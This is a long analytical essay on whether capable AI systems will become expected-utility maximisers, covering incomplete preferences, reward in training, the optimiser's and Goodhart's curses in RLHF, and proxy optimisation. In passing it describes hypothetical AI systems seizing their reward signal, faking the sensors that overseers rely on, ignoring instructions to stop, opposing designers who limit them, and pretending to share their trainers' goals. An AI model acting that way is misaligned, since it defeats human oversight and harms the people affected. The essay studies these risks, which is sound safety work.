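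### Committees and contracts

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) offers a candidate for a useful system with incomplete preferences. It starts from a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for one with both. But they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

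Nobody can pump money out of a committee whose members each have a veto, because it never makes a change that leaves a member worse off. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. His main real-world example is a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, but in general no utility function describes a market's overall preferences. As prices move, some traders get richer and others poorer, so the market's later choices depend on the path it took. Wentworth suggested that committees of this kind could replace utility functions in many models, though he left open how they would deal with uncertainty.

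He has since changed his mind. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, convinced him that a committee with vetoes does waste opportunities, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument. In their example, John and David have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
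| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy and then to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they are stuck with mushroom, though both would rather have pepperoni. They could avoid this by signing a contract beforehand in which John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint preferences would then be complete, running from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

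This contract might be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose that in the next 80 evenings they expect to have mushroom and get an offer of anchovy 20 times, and to have anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni 60 times. David would gain 2 on each of the 20 evenings and lose 1 on each of the 60, so he would be 20 worse off and wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. Say they roll a die when they sign, and David gives up his veto only on a 1 or a 2. They can then expect 20 swaps of each kind. On average, they will have anchovy as often as before, but 20 mushroom pizzas will turn into pepperoni. David and John can each expect to gain 40 and lose 20, so both are better off.

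Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank some C against either of them. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has a reason to complete them. If there are no such cases, the options fall into tiers, and we can number the tiers to get a utility function. These numbers only rank the tiers, but expected utility theory also needs the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous, and it assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely.

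They also point out an odd implication. If real markets have no single utility function, as most economists think, somebody should be able to make money by arranging these contracts. But the contracts may cost more to arrange than they are worth.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that he thinks the waste comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. He proposes that an agent should rule out a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It can then pick any of the others. An agent that follows this rule sees that it could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which beats keeping mushroom, so it makes at least the first swap. It does this without a contract, and it still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

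The rule works only if the agent looks ahead. But an agent that doesn't look ahead never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to complete its preferences either. A designer or a training process might do it instead, and Thornley accepts that this is possible. He adds that even then the benefit depends on which trades are likely. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing A means missing a chance to get something better than A, and half the time, choosing B means missing something better than B. Its chance of missing out is

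0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. A designer who made it always choose A, or always choose B, would achieve nothing.

Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. For example, when someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Wentworth thinks rules like Thornley's depend on small, fully known sets of choices, which are a poor model of the real world.

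Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) describes an agent with incomplete preferences that compares whole plans, which specify what it will do in each contingency. The agent picks any plan that is acceptable to it now, as long as no other currently acceptable plan was strictly better from an earlier point of view. Petersen adapts this rule from Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. He proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

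The agent might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, once it had made enough choices. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. If the agent hadn't thought of some of the options it later meets, its earlier choices can fill in some of the gaps in its preferences. Petersen proves that there is a permanent limit to how far the gaps can be filled this way, and that none are filled if no new options appear.

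A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule "frontloads" the problem, so that the agent completes its preferences at the start. This is partly right. If plans can include coin tosses, any plan that no other plan dominates is also the best plan under some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions. So once the agent has picked a plan, an observer could describe the agent as maximising that sum. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights in advance, so the observer couldn't have used this description to predict the plan.

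After the exchange, Thornley has a good case that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being incompetent, but it is less clear that the gaps would last. An agent with a gap between x and y has no particular reason to keep it, because if it came to prefer x, it would only be choosing an option it already found acceptable. Thornley calls this a serious limitation, since he hopes to use such gaps to build machines that let people switch them off.

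### Is it worth being unexploitable?

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, makes a different objection, about independence. In the Allais example, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to B before the coin toss, and pays again to move it back if the coin lands tails. It pays the second penny only because, after seeing tails, it no longer cares about what would have happened on heads. An agent that chose a plan before the toss and stuck to it would leave the switch at B and get the gamble it paid for. Garrabrant thinks that arguments for expected utility generally depend on agents not sticking to their plans. If he is right, the exploitation argument fails for agents that stick to theirs. Bales notes this possibility but sets it aside.

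Bales starts his own case with continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate it. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of something terrible, and the same penny to avoid a 1% chance or any smaller one. This is odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. A well-meaning machine might behave like this if it thought that the suffering of infinitely many people would be infinitely bad. It wouldn't be easy to cheat, either. If a stranger offered it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether there was a better use for the money.

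He also doubts that developers' efforts would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one in the three friends' holiday vote. They keep doing so despite fierce competition, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. More intelligence might even make consistency harder, since an agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to reconcile.

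Immunity to money pumps is less useful than it looks. An exploitable preference usually does harm only if somebody exploits it, and that person would have to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it, and have the right goods to trade. Someone like that could also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect an agent against any of these.

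Immunity also requires developers to work on making a system's preferences consistent, when they could have spent that effort on teaching it about finance. Even a close approximation to expected utility maximisation takes computation.

Removing an inconsistency can even make things worse by the system's own standards. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is helping to train its successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then be willing to give something up to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C. This is a problem for the view, going back to Omohundro, that a system able to improve itself will fix any inconsistency it finds.

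Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits, so we shouldn't expect capable systems to satisfy all the axioms. This leaves the weaker claims of Grace and Yudkowsky mostly intact. Bales thinks it reasonable to expect some pressure towards expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations that systems often meet and where somebody might actually exploit them. Many of these situations will involve people, so a system that is far from a perfect maximiser might still look like one in most of its dealings with us.

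### What training reinforces

How strong this push is depends partly on how developers train AI systems. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning is just a signal that changes the system by strengthening whatever computations led to it. On this account, the reward is not the system's utility function, and a well-trained system need not want reward or try to get as much of it as possible.

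Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits that got the rubbish there, such as grabbing litter when it comes into view. If the robot later learns that it could press the button itself, it may still not do so, because training has only strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish. Turner expects training to produce a collection of dispositions like these, each active in certain contexts.

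A system "wireheads" if it seizes control of its own reward signal. Shah regards this as a problem with systems that explicitly maximise their total reward, however they get it. A system that judged changes to itself by the standards it had before the change would have no reason to wirehead. Shah sees no need to build reward maximisers, but says he doesn't know how to reliably avoid problems like this.

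Training could still produce a system that seeks reward. If a robot happens to think about what its trainer will reward, and this helps it score well, training will strengthen that habit too. The habit would be especially useful when trainers reward something slightly different from what they intended, because a robot that only knew how to deal with rubbish would then score worse. It would also carry over to new tasks more easily than a habit of grabbing litter. Turner's argument shows that we shouldn't assume a trained system wants reward, but some still might.

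A system can also be a maximiser without caring about reward. The robot might come to value clean floors and pursue them with a maximiser's consistency. Turner gives a reason to doubt that it would start out this way, since its habits could easily conflict. For example, it might keep dropping litter to get out of people's way and then going back for it. But this robot would be wasting effort by its own standards, so the pressure Grace describes would apply to it too.

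## The case from Goodhart's law against maximising

An agent is under pressure to become a maximiser only if maximising is good for it, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that it always is. An agent can maximise only what it can evaluate, and its evaluations contain errors. Searching harder for the option with the highest score also tends to favour options whose scores are too high. Past some point, the extra searching may do more harm than good. The amount of harm depends on the kind of errors and on whether the score was meant to serve the agent or its builders.

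### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let μ stand for an option's true value and v for its estimate. You pick option k, which has the highest estimate, while option m is really the best. Then

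μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first step holds because vₖ is at least as high as vₘ, and the second because μₘ is at least as high as μₖ. The left-hand side is the amount by which the true value of your choice exceeds its estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are right on average. So, on average, the true value of your choice can't be higher than its estimate, and it is lower if there is any chance of picking the wrong option.

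Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the errors in your estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if you pick the option with the highest estimate, your average disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options it is about 2.

The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. If the true values of the three options are 1 apart, you pick the best one 73% of the time and your average disappointment is 0.54. If they are 3 apart, you pick the best one 98% of the time and your average disappointment is 0.07. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a mistake in their simulation had produced average disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.00.

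Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what you would have expected before doing the analysis. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², an option with estimate v is worth on average

m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When m is 0 and both variances are 1, an option estimated at 3 is worth 1.5 on average. Half the variation in the estimates comes from errors, so on average half of any unusually high estimate is error. Corrected estimates like this 1.5 aren't too high on average, even for the top option, because each is the average true value given everything you have seen, including which option came top.

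In this example the correction halves every estimate, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone unaware of the optimiser's curse would make the same choices but be disappointed more often. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, an option estimated at 4 with an error variance of 9 is worth only 0.4 on average, so the option estimated at 3 is better.

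A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are unreliable because someone rolled two twenty-sided dice for each box and added the difference to the true number. The highest of these labels is 60, so anyone who goes by the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

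### A raffle with too many prizes

This problem gets worse as the number of options grows. In an example from Alex Turner, a raffle winner can choose one prize. One option is a book worth 10 to her, and her estimate of its value has a standard deviation of 1. The rest are widgets worth 1 each, but she is bad at judging widgets, so her estimates of their values have a standard deviation of 4.

Among n widgets, the one that looks best has an average apparent value of 1 + 4eₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

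| Number of widgets | eₙ | Apparent value of the best-looking widget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.0 |

With 10 widgets she usually takes the book. With 50, the best-looking widget is expected to look as good as the book, and she takes a widget nearly half the time. With 1,000 she almost always takes a widget. The extra widgets give her more chances to make a large mistake, even though her judgement is no worse.

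She could avoid this if she knew that widgets are rarely worth much. A vaguer prior might not be enough. Suppose she thinks that prizes are worth about 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. She corrects a widget estimated at 14 to about 10.5, and a book estimated at 10 to about 9.8, so she still takes the widget. She would do better to notice that her 1,000 widget estimates average about 1. Smith and Winkler similarly suggest using the estimates to help set the prior. But this works only because there are many widgets of the same kind, and it would not help much with a single unfamiliar option that she had badly misjudged.

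### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky's Goodhart's curse applies this reasoning to mistakes in a utility function. Suppose people care about V and try to convey it to a machine, which ends up with the utility function U. Even if U is right on average across all possible plans, the plan with the highest U is likely to be one for which U is too high. It is especially likely to be the kind of plan for which they conveyed V badly, just as the raffle winner is likely to choose something she can't judge.

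The problem can arise simply because the machine searches for a high U, even if it isn't looking for loopholes and doesn't want to thwart anyone. A more capable machine can consider more plans, so Yudkowsky expects the problem to get worse as machines improve, and small, previously harmless mistakes to become important.

He also accepts that nobody had worked out exactly when the curse applies. For instance, if U and V are normally distributed and positively correlated, the machine still gains by selecting harder, like Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator with a noisy metric. The argument against maximising depends on cases in which a harder search gives a worse result.

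### When harder selection stops helping

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) identifies one such case. It treats the score U as the sum of the true value V and an independent error X. Someone keeps only the options that score above a threshold. How the average true value of these options changes as the threshold rises depends on how often very large errors occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Wealth is one example. Human height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

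Suppose V and X both have a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed. As before, half of any high score is error on average. If you keep only options with scores above 100, their average true value is over 50, so you do best by selecting as hard as you can.

Now suppose V is the same, but the probability that X exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The average true value of the options you keep changes roughly like this:

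| Threshold | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Moderate selection helps because it rules out many poor options. But an error above 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, while a true value near 100 is practically impossible. Almost every option that scores above 100 therefore does so because of a large error, and its true value is about what you would get by choosing at random.

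*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If true values have no upper limit, and the errors are independent of them and have sufficiently light tails, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails and the true values have lighter ones, the average true value returns to what it was without selection.

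"Catastrophic" here means only that the selected options are no better than random ones. They aren't worse either, so this result doesn't show that a maximiser would do damage. But it shows that selecting moderately can be better than selecting as hard as possible, even when the score has no systematic error about what is valuable.

Kwa and colleagues also apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers use people's judgements to build a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to get high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, in the hope of keeping its answers among those the reward model scores accurately. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are.

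If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. A language model could behave as before except that once in every 10,000 answers it produced text that the reward model wrongly scored at a million. This would raise its average score by 100 without making its answers any more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy enough tails, the average score can be as high as you like while the penalty is as close to zero as you like. They don't claim that training would always produce such a strategy.

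Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text were close to normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for 16,000 pieces of text written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also used an optimisation method to search for text that the larger model would wrongly score very highly. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and would greatly increase the penalty. So these models' errors are probably light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward might be different.

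Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they are not. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution. Options with V between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. But as the threshold rises, almost all the options that pass are mediocre ones with large errors, and their average true value never gets beyond about 1. If the error had the same distribution for every option, that average would grow without limit.

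### What a proxy leaves out

A worse problem arises if the proxy competes with what it leaves out. Thomas and Kwa set this case aside because earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, had already covered it. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines the model from that 2020 paper and tries to improve on it.

The model represents the state of the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and raising it uses more of some limited resource. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them and increases whenever one of those does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature left out of the proxy is at its lowest possible level.

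To see why, suppose some feature that the proxy leaves out were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would not affect the proxy but would free some of the resource. Using that resource on a feature the proxy includes would increase the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum. This is what happened to the wetland that the designers left out of the utility function, and the theorem shows that the result doesn't depend on the particular function in that example.

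Neth gives the example of a university department that uses the number of papers it publishes as a proxy for research success. At first, trying to publish more may improve its research. Eventually the only way to publish more is to spend less time on each paper, and the department sends journals many variations of the same paper.

The proof requires every feature to use up resources. This isn't true of features that help to produce what the proxy measures. A factory that maximises output has a reason to keep its workers healthy if sick workers produce less, even though its proxy doesn't measure health. It loses this reason once it can replace the workers with machines. So a proxy may work well for a long time because the things it omits help to increase it, and then fail when someone finds a more efficient way to increase it without them.

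The theorem also doesn't imply that true utility falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a technical condition under which, they argue, it eventually will. Neth objects that the condition guarantees a fall only if the lowest possible level of some unmentioned feature is low enough, which it might not be. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail even with such a limit.

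His own example has two features, x and y, neither of which can be below 0. The feasible states are those for which

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

True utility is x + y, but the proxy is just x. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, so true utility is about 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which gives a true utility of only about 4.25.

Suppose the world starts with x = 3 and y = 3. One way to maximise the proxy is to increase x until the resources run out, and then to keep increasing it by giving up y:

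| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

True utility rises a little at first and then falls well below its starting level. Most of the fall happens near the end, where increasing x from 4 to 4.25 improves the proxy by about 6% but reduces true utility by almost 30%. A system that stopped at 4 would have scored nearly as high on the proxy and done much better on what people care about.

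If the world instead starts with x = 2 and y = 2, true utility is 4, and maximising the proxy raises it to 4.25. Stopping early would raise it more, but anyone who had to choose between maximising this proxy and doing nothing should maximise it.

Neth's condition for a proxy to make things worse, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which this feature is at its minimum is worse than the current state. The starting point (3, 3) meets this condition, because no feasible state with y = 0 has a true utility above 4.25, but the starting point (2, 2) does not. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy must end in a state worse than the current one, since by the theorem the feature will reach its minimum.

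This conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, so the dispute is about how often the condition holds. The condition seems plausible when things are going fairly well and the proxy omits something important, but it is less plausible when things are already very bad. Neth also points out that the theorem only describes where maximisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. A weak optimiser might improve the proxy for years without reaching the point where true utility falls.

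Neth concludes that decision theory leads to a dilemma. We are supposed to maximise a utility function, but we can't write down one that includes everything we value. We can write down a simple proxy, such as money or the number of papers published, but maximising it is likely to end badly. He thinks this is a problem for cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism as well as for AI.

One way to try to avoid the dilemma is to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantees that we maximise some utility function without having to write it down. Neth replies that this gives very little guidance, since a machine could satisfy the axioms and still kill everyone. Another option is to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the features that currently matter most and least. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this works, but it requires people to measure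 how much each feature contributes to true utility, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

### Does the agent itself have a reason to stop?

We can use these results to argue against maximising in two ways. The first argument is that an agent with fallible evaluations will do worse by its own standards if it searches for the highest score. The second is that people who can specify only a proxy for what they want have a reason to build a system that does not maximise it. The arguments are easy to confuse because both involve a score that does not match what somebody wants.

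Turner uses himself as an example of an agent. He cares about his brother, but presumably not in a way that perfectly matches what his brother values. If Goodhart's curse makes any such mismatch disastrous, a sufficiently intelligent Turner would eventually do something terrible to his brother. He doesn't believe he would. He accepts that if he rated a huge number of plans for improving himself and chose the highest-rated one, he might do worse than by doing nothing, because some plans would look deceptively good to him. But he wouldn't choose a plan that way, because he knows about this risk.

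Turner applies the same idea to the design of AI systems. Suppose one system aims to get diamonds, and another aims to get a high score from a grader that judges how many diamonds a plan would produce. If some plan would trick the grader into giving a very high score, the second system has a reason to find it, while the first has a reason to avoid being tricked, because it would end up with fewer diamonds. In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner explains that he objects to designs that make a system optimise a grader's output, rather than to planning itself, because such designs work only if nobody can fool the grader.

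Turner's example of his brother is weak evidence. It relies on introspection about a situation no one has been in, and Turner now thinks his original presentation was somewhat confused. A defender of Goodhart's curse could say that people seem safe only because they don't search very hard. But Turner's point about how to choose doesn't depend on the example. An agent that knows its evaluations are unreliable, and that a wide search will exploit this, has a reason not to carry out the search and act on the result.

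This is a reason not to calculate a score for every option and pick the highest, but not a reason to give up expected utility maximisation in the "as if" sense. If the raffle winner ignores the widgets because she knows she can't judge them, she gets a better prize on average. Similarly, a maximiser with limited computing power would have to decide how long to search and which estimates to trust, and it could stop early because it expected a longer search to mislead it. An agent that follows Turner's advice may therefore come closer to maximising expected utility than one that explicitly tries to.

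The remaining argument is practical. No real agent has a perfect prior or knows exactly how reliable each of its estimates is, and a wide search will also find flaws in the agent's corrections for error. An agent may therefore do better with simple rules, such as refusing to consider strange plans that it can't check. These rules will sometimes make it pass up a good opportunity, so its choices may not fit any simple utility function exactly. That supports the view that capable agents needn't be perfect maximisers, but an agent that learns to trust its evaluations more will have less use for such rules.

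### Can a maximiser be cautious?

In a related reply, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Stuart Armstrong argues that maximising expected utility can work well if the utility function includes everything we know, especially what we know about our own uncertainty.

Suppose an agent knows that people care about 5 particular variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. All 1,005 variables start at 0. The agent has 1,000 units of a resource, and putting s units into a variable raises it to √s.

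If the agent maximises the average of the 5 known variables, it spends 200 on each, raising them to about 14, and nothing on the other 100. The average of all 105 variables that people care about is then only 0.67.

Suppose the agent instead maximises the expected average of all 105 variables. Each unknown variable has a 1 in 10 chance of mattering, so the agent spends about 67 on each known variable and 0.67 on each unknown one. The known variables reach about 8.2 and the unknown ones about 0.8. The average of all 105 is now 1.17, although the agent still doesn't know which ones matter.

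Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables 40 times as hard to raise. An agent that maximises the average almost ignores them, which is a problem if people need at least a little of everything they care about. So he changes the utility function to the *lowest* of the 105 variables. If 40 variables are harder to raise, the chance that people care about at least one of them is over 98%, so the agent has to treat all 1,005 variables as important and raises each to about 0.6. This agent is a strict maximiser, but it doesn't sacrifice any variable that might matter.

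The example shows that maximising doesn't have to mean pushing a few quantities to extremes. It also answers much of the argument about the agent's own interests, because an agent that is uncertain about what it wants can account for that uncertainty and still maximise. Neth's dilemma doesn't apply to the agent in the example, because its utility function includes every feature that people might care about.

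But somebody has to provide the list of variables. If people also care about a variable that nobody thought to include, the agent spends nothing on it, so it stays at 0. The result is then worth nothing when judged by its lowest variable, however careful the agent was with the others. Armstrong recognises this difficulty and suggests that the agent could generate possible variables by studying people, though he isn't sure this would work. He also assumes that people want every variable to be higher, and he says the model doesn't really deal with other agents who try to exploit it, or with values that change.

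A commenter objects that optimisation can also change how known variables relate to each other, or have perverse effects on them. Armstrong replies that an agent that expects this would become more cautious. This is true, but the caution only helps with changes the agent expects.

Yudkowsky describes a machine that becomes confident for the wrong reason. Its developers define human values in terms of what goes on in human brains. At first the machine has little information about brains, so it takes people's protests as evidence that it has misunderstood their values. It later scans a brain in detail and finds that, according to the definition, the best outcome is to give everyone heroin. People tell it to stop, but it is no longer uncertain about what the definition implies, so it ignores them.

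The machine reasoned correctly at each stage. The developers' definition was wrong from the start, and the machine's ignorance about brains had hidden the error. Armstrong is therefore right that the fault lies in the utility function and not in maximisation. That doesn't help designers much if they can't write a better utility function, because their description of the machine's uncertainty is also a proxy.

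### Why designers might want less than a maximiser

Grace thinks this gives developers a reason not to build maximisers. Customers want goal-directed systems because it is convenient to hand over an objective and let the system work out how to achieve it. A system that maximised a slightly wrong objective could cause a catastrophe, but well before that, it would do many smaller things its users didn't want. If so, the most profitable system is probably a pseudo-agent that achieves much of what its users want without too many side effects.

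Grace offers anecdotal evidence that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A firm might have similar reasons to prefer an AI system that does its job in familiar ways, even if a more ambitious system would sometimes do it better.

Neth's example can illustrate the limits of this incentive. If a customer cares equally about x and y but can specify only x, she would prefer a system that stops when x reaches 4 to one that continues to 4.25. If only other people care about y, as with clean air in another town, she would prefer the system that continues. Grace accepts that some of the harm will fall on others, so she expects the market to produce systems with more agency than would be best for society. She still sees no reason to expect the market to favour very high agency.

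The incentive is also weaker if customers can't see the harm. They can easily see the proxy, which they chose because they could specify or measure it, but what it leaves out may be hard to measure or may get worse only slowly. Neth similarly points out that it can be hard to notice when a proxy has started to fail, because the effects may be delayed and other causes may be affecting true utility at the same time. In the table above, true utility is 6 both at the start and when x reaches 4, so someone who checked only at those two points would see that the proxy had improved and find no harm, even though the next small increase in x would do much more damage.

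This argument is still stronger than the one about the agent's own interests, because it doesn't depend on the agent making mistakes. A system could know exactly how to maximise x, and people who also cared about y would still be better off if it didn't. A better utility function would give them the same benefit, but if they can't write one, limiting how far the system pursues x may be the next best option.

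But the argument gives the system itself no reason to hold back. Suppose the system values only x, which its designers use as a proxy for x + y. When y falls to 0, the system loses nothing it values, and it would regard stopping at 4 as a needless loss of 0.25. Learning that its designers wanted it to stop there would not change what it wanted.

So Goodhart's law doesn't show that a capable system will choose to stop maximising. It could even give a maximiser a reason to oppose its designers, who would want to limit it once they saw what was happening to y. A system like Armstrong's agent, which regards its utility function as a fallible guide to what people want, would have some reason of its own to be careful, but not in cases where it was confident and wrong.

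## Whether the danger depends on maximisation

Designing a system not to maximise would make people safer only if the danger comes from maximising. The argument for catastrophe has six steps, and some rely on maximisation much more than others.

The first step, that developers will build systems far more capable than humans, is about what the systems can do, regardless of how they make choices. The essay *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Evolution had trouble giving people larger brains, partly because a much wider birth canal would make walking upright difficult, but giving an AI system ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. A pseudo-agent could benefit from those chips as much as a maximiser could.

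The second step, that these systems will be goal-directed, becomes easier to defend. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably. They expect people to build such systems because people have things they want done. The argument also covers a machine that only suggests plans, because the machine and the people who carry out its plans together make up a goal-directed system. Jenner and Treutlein think one can make the case for catastrophe without mentioning utility maximisation.

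Replacing "maximiser" with "goal-directed system" could change the conclusion at the third and fourth steps. These steps concern how much harm a mistaken goal does and whether a system acts on its reasons to seek power.

### Small differences in goals

People disagree about values, and might still disagree after long reflection. Grace concludes that human values cover a range. If an AI system's values fell within that range, a future it controlled might be no worse for you than one controlled by other people. So even if developers can't copy human values exactly, we still need to know how close they can get and how close is close enough.

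Grace also doubts that training would produce errors like leaving out the wetland. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone who writes down human values from memory may leave out something important, whereas a system that learns them from many examples might make small errors throughout. She accepts that a system might only pretend to share the goals its trainers wanted, in which case its real goals could be almost anything.

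Jenner and Treutlein reply that a utility function can be slightly wrong in two very different ways. Suppose the true function U and the proxy U′ never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option that the proxy rates highest, and b the option that is really best. Then

U(a) ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

If the proxy is never wrong by more than 1 point out of 100, the option that maximises it is at most 2 points worse than the best option available. Maximisation therefore does little harm in this case, however capable the system is.

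The other kind of proxy is almost exactly right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few unusual ones. For example, a system might take over all the sensors people use to check on it and make everything look fine. If its training rewarded whatever people approved of, this plan would score very well. Jenner and Treutlein think the comparison with faces has the same problem. A generator produces realistic faces by imitating examples, but if you search for the image a face detector rates most face-like, you don't get a face. Imitation also can't be enough for superhuman performance, since there are no examples of it to imitate.

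So the third step still needs something like maximisation to show that a nearly correct goal leads to disaster. A system that picks a familiar way of pleasing people is unlikely to find the plan to fake the sensors, while one that searches widely for the highest score may well find it. But the search doesn't have to be exhaustive or perfectly consistent, so a system that is far from a maximiser could still find the plan. And if the system's goal is badly wrong, even a modest tendency to pursue it could do harm.

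### Opportunities that a pseudo-agent passes up

Any pseudo-agent can pass up good opportunities to pursue its goal, but some would pass up far more than others. Grace calls systems "weak pseudo-agents" if they make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximisers than humans do. Such a system might not look for new ways to bring about the outcome or try to become more consistent. For example, a programming agent could realise that seizing more computers would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, yet still respond to requests for code by simply thinking about the code.

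Grace imagines a world full of these systems, some trading shares, some directing traffic, and some trying to make Walmart profitable. The Walmart system plans strategically and forecasts what competitors will do, but it doesn't invent a technology for controlling shoppers' brains, because it behaves like someone trying to run a profitable shop. If capable systems turn out like this, the fourth step of the argument fails for most of them, because they would have reasons to seek power but usually wouldn't act on those reasons.

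But a pseudo-agent could still be dangerous. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along her spectrum from thermostat to maximiser, yet are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. She also suspects that the spectrum has more than one dimension. For example, a system might evaluate its options quite consistently but have little tendency to modify itself. Such a system could do harm by consistently pursuing its goal, even if it never became more coherent after its developers finished it.

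Grace's most general objection is that nobody has measured the quantities the argument depends on. These include the strength of the pressure toward coherence and how close to a maximiser a system must be to cause a disaster. Without some idea of both, we can't tell whether the pressure would lead to disaster within any particular period.

### Difficult tasks and later generations

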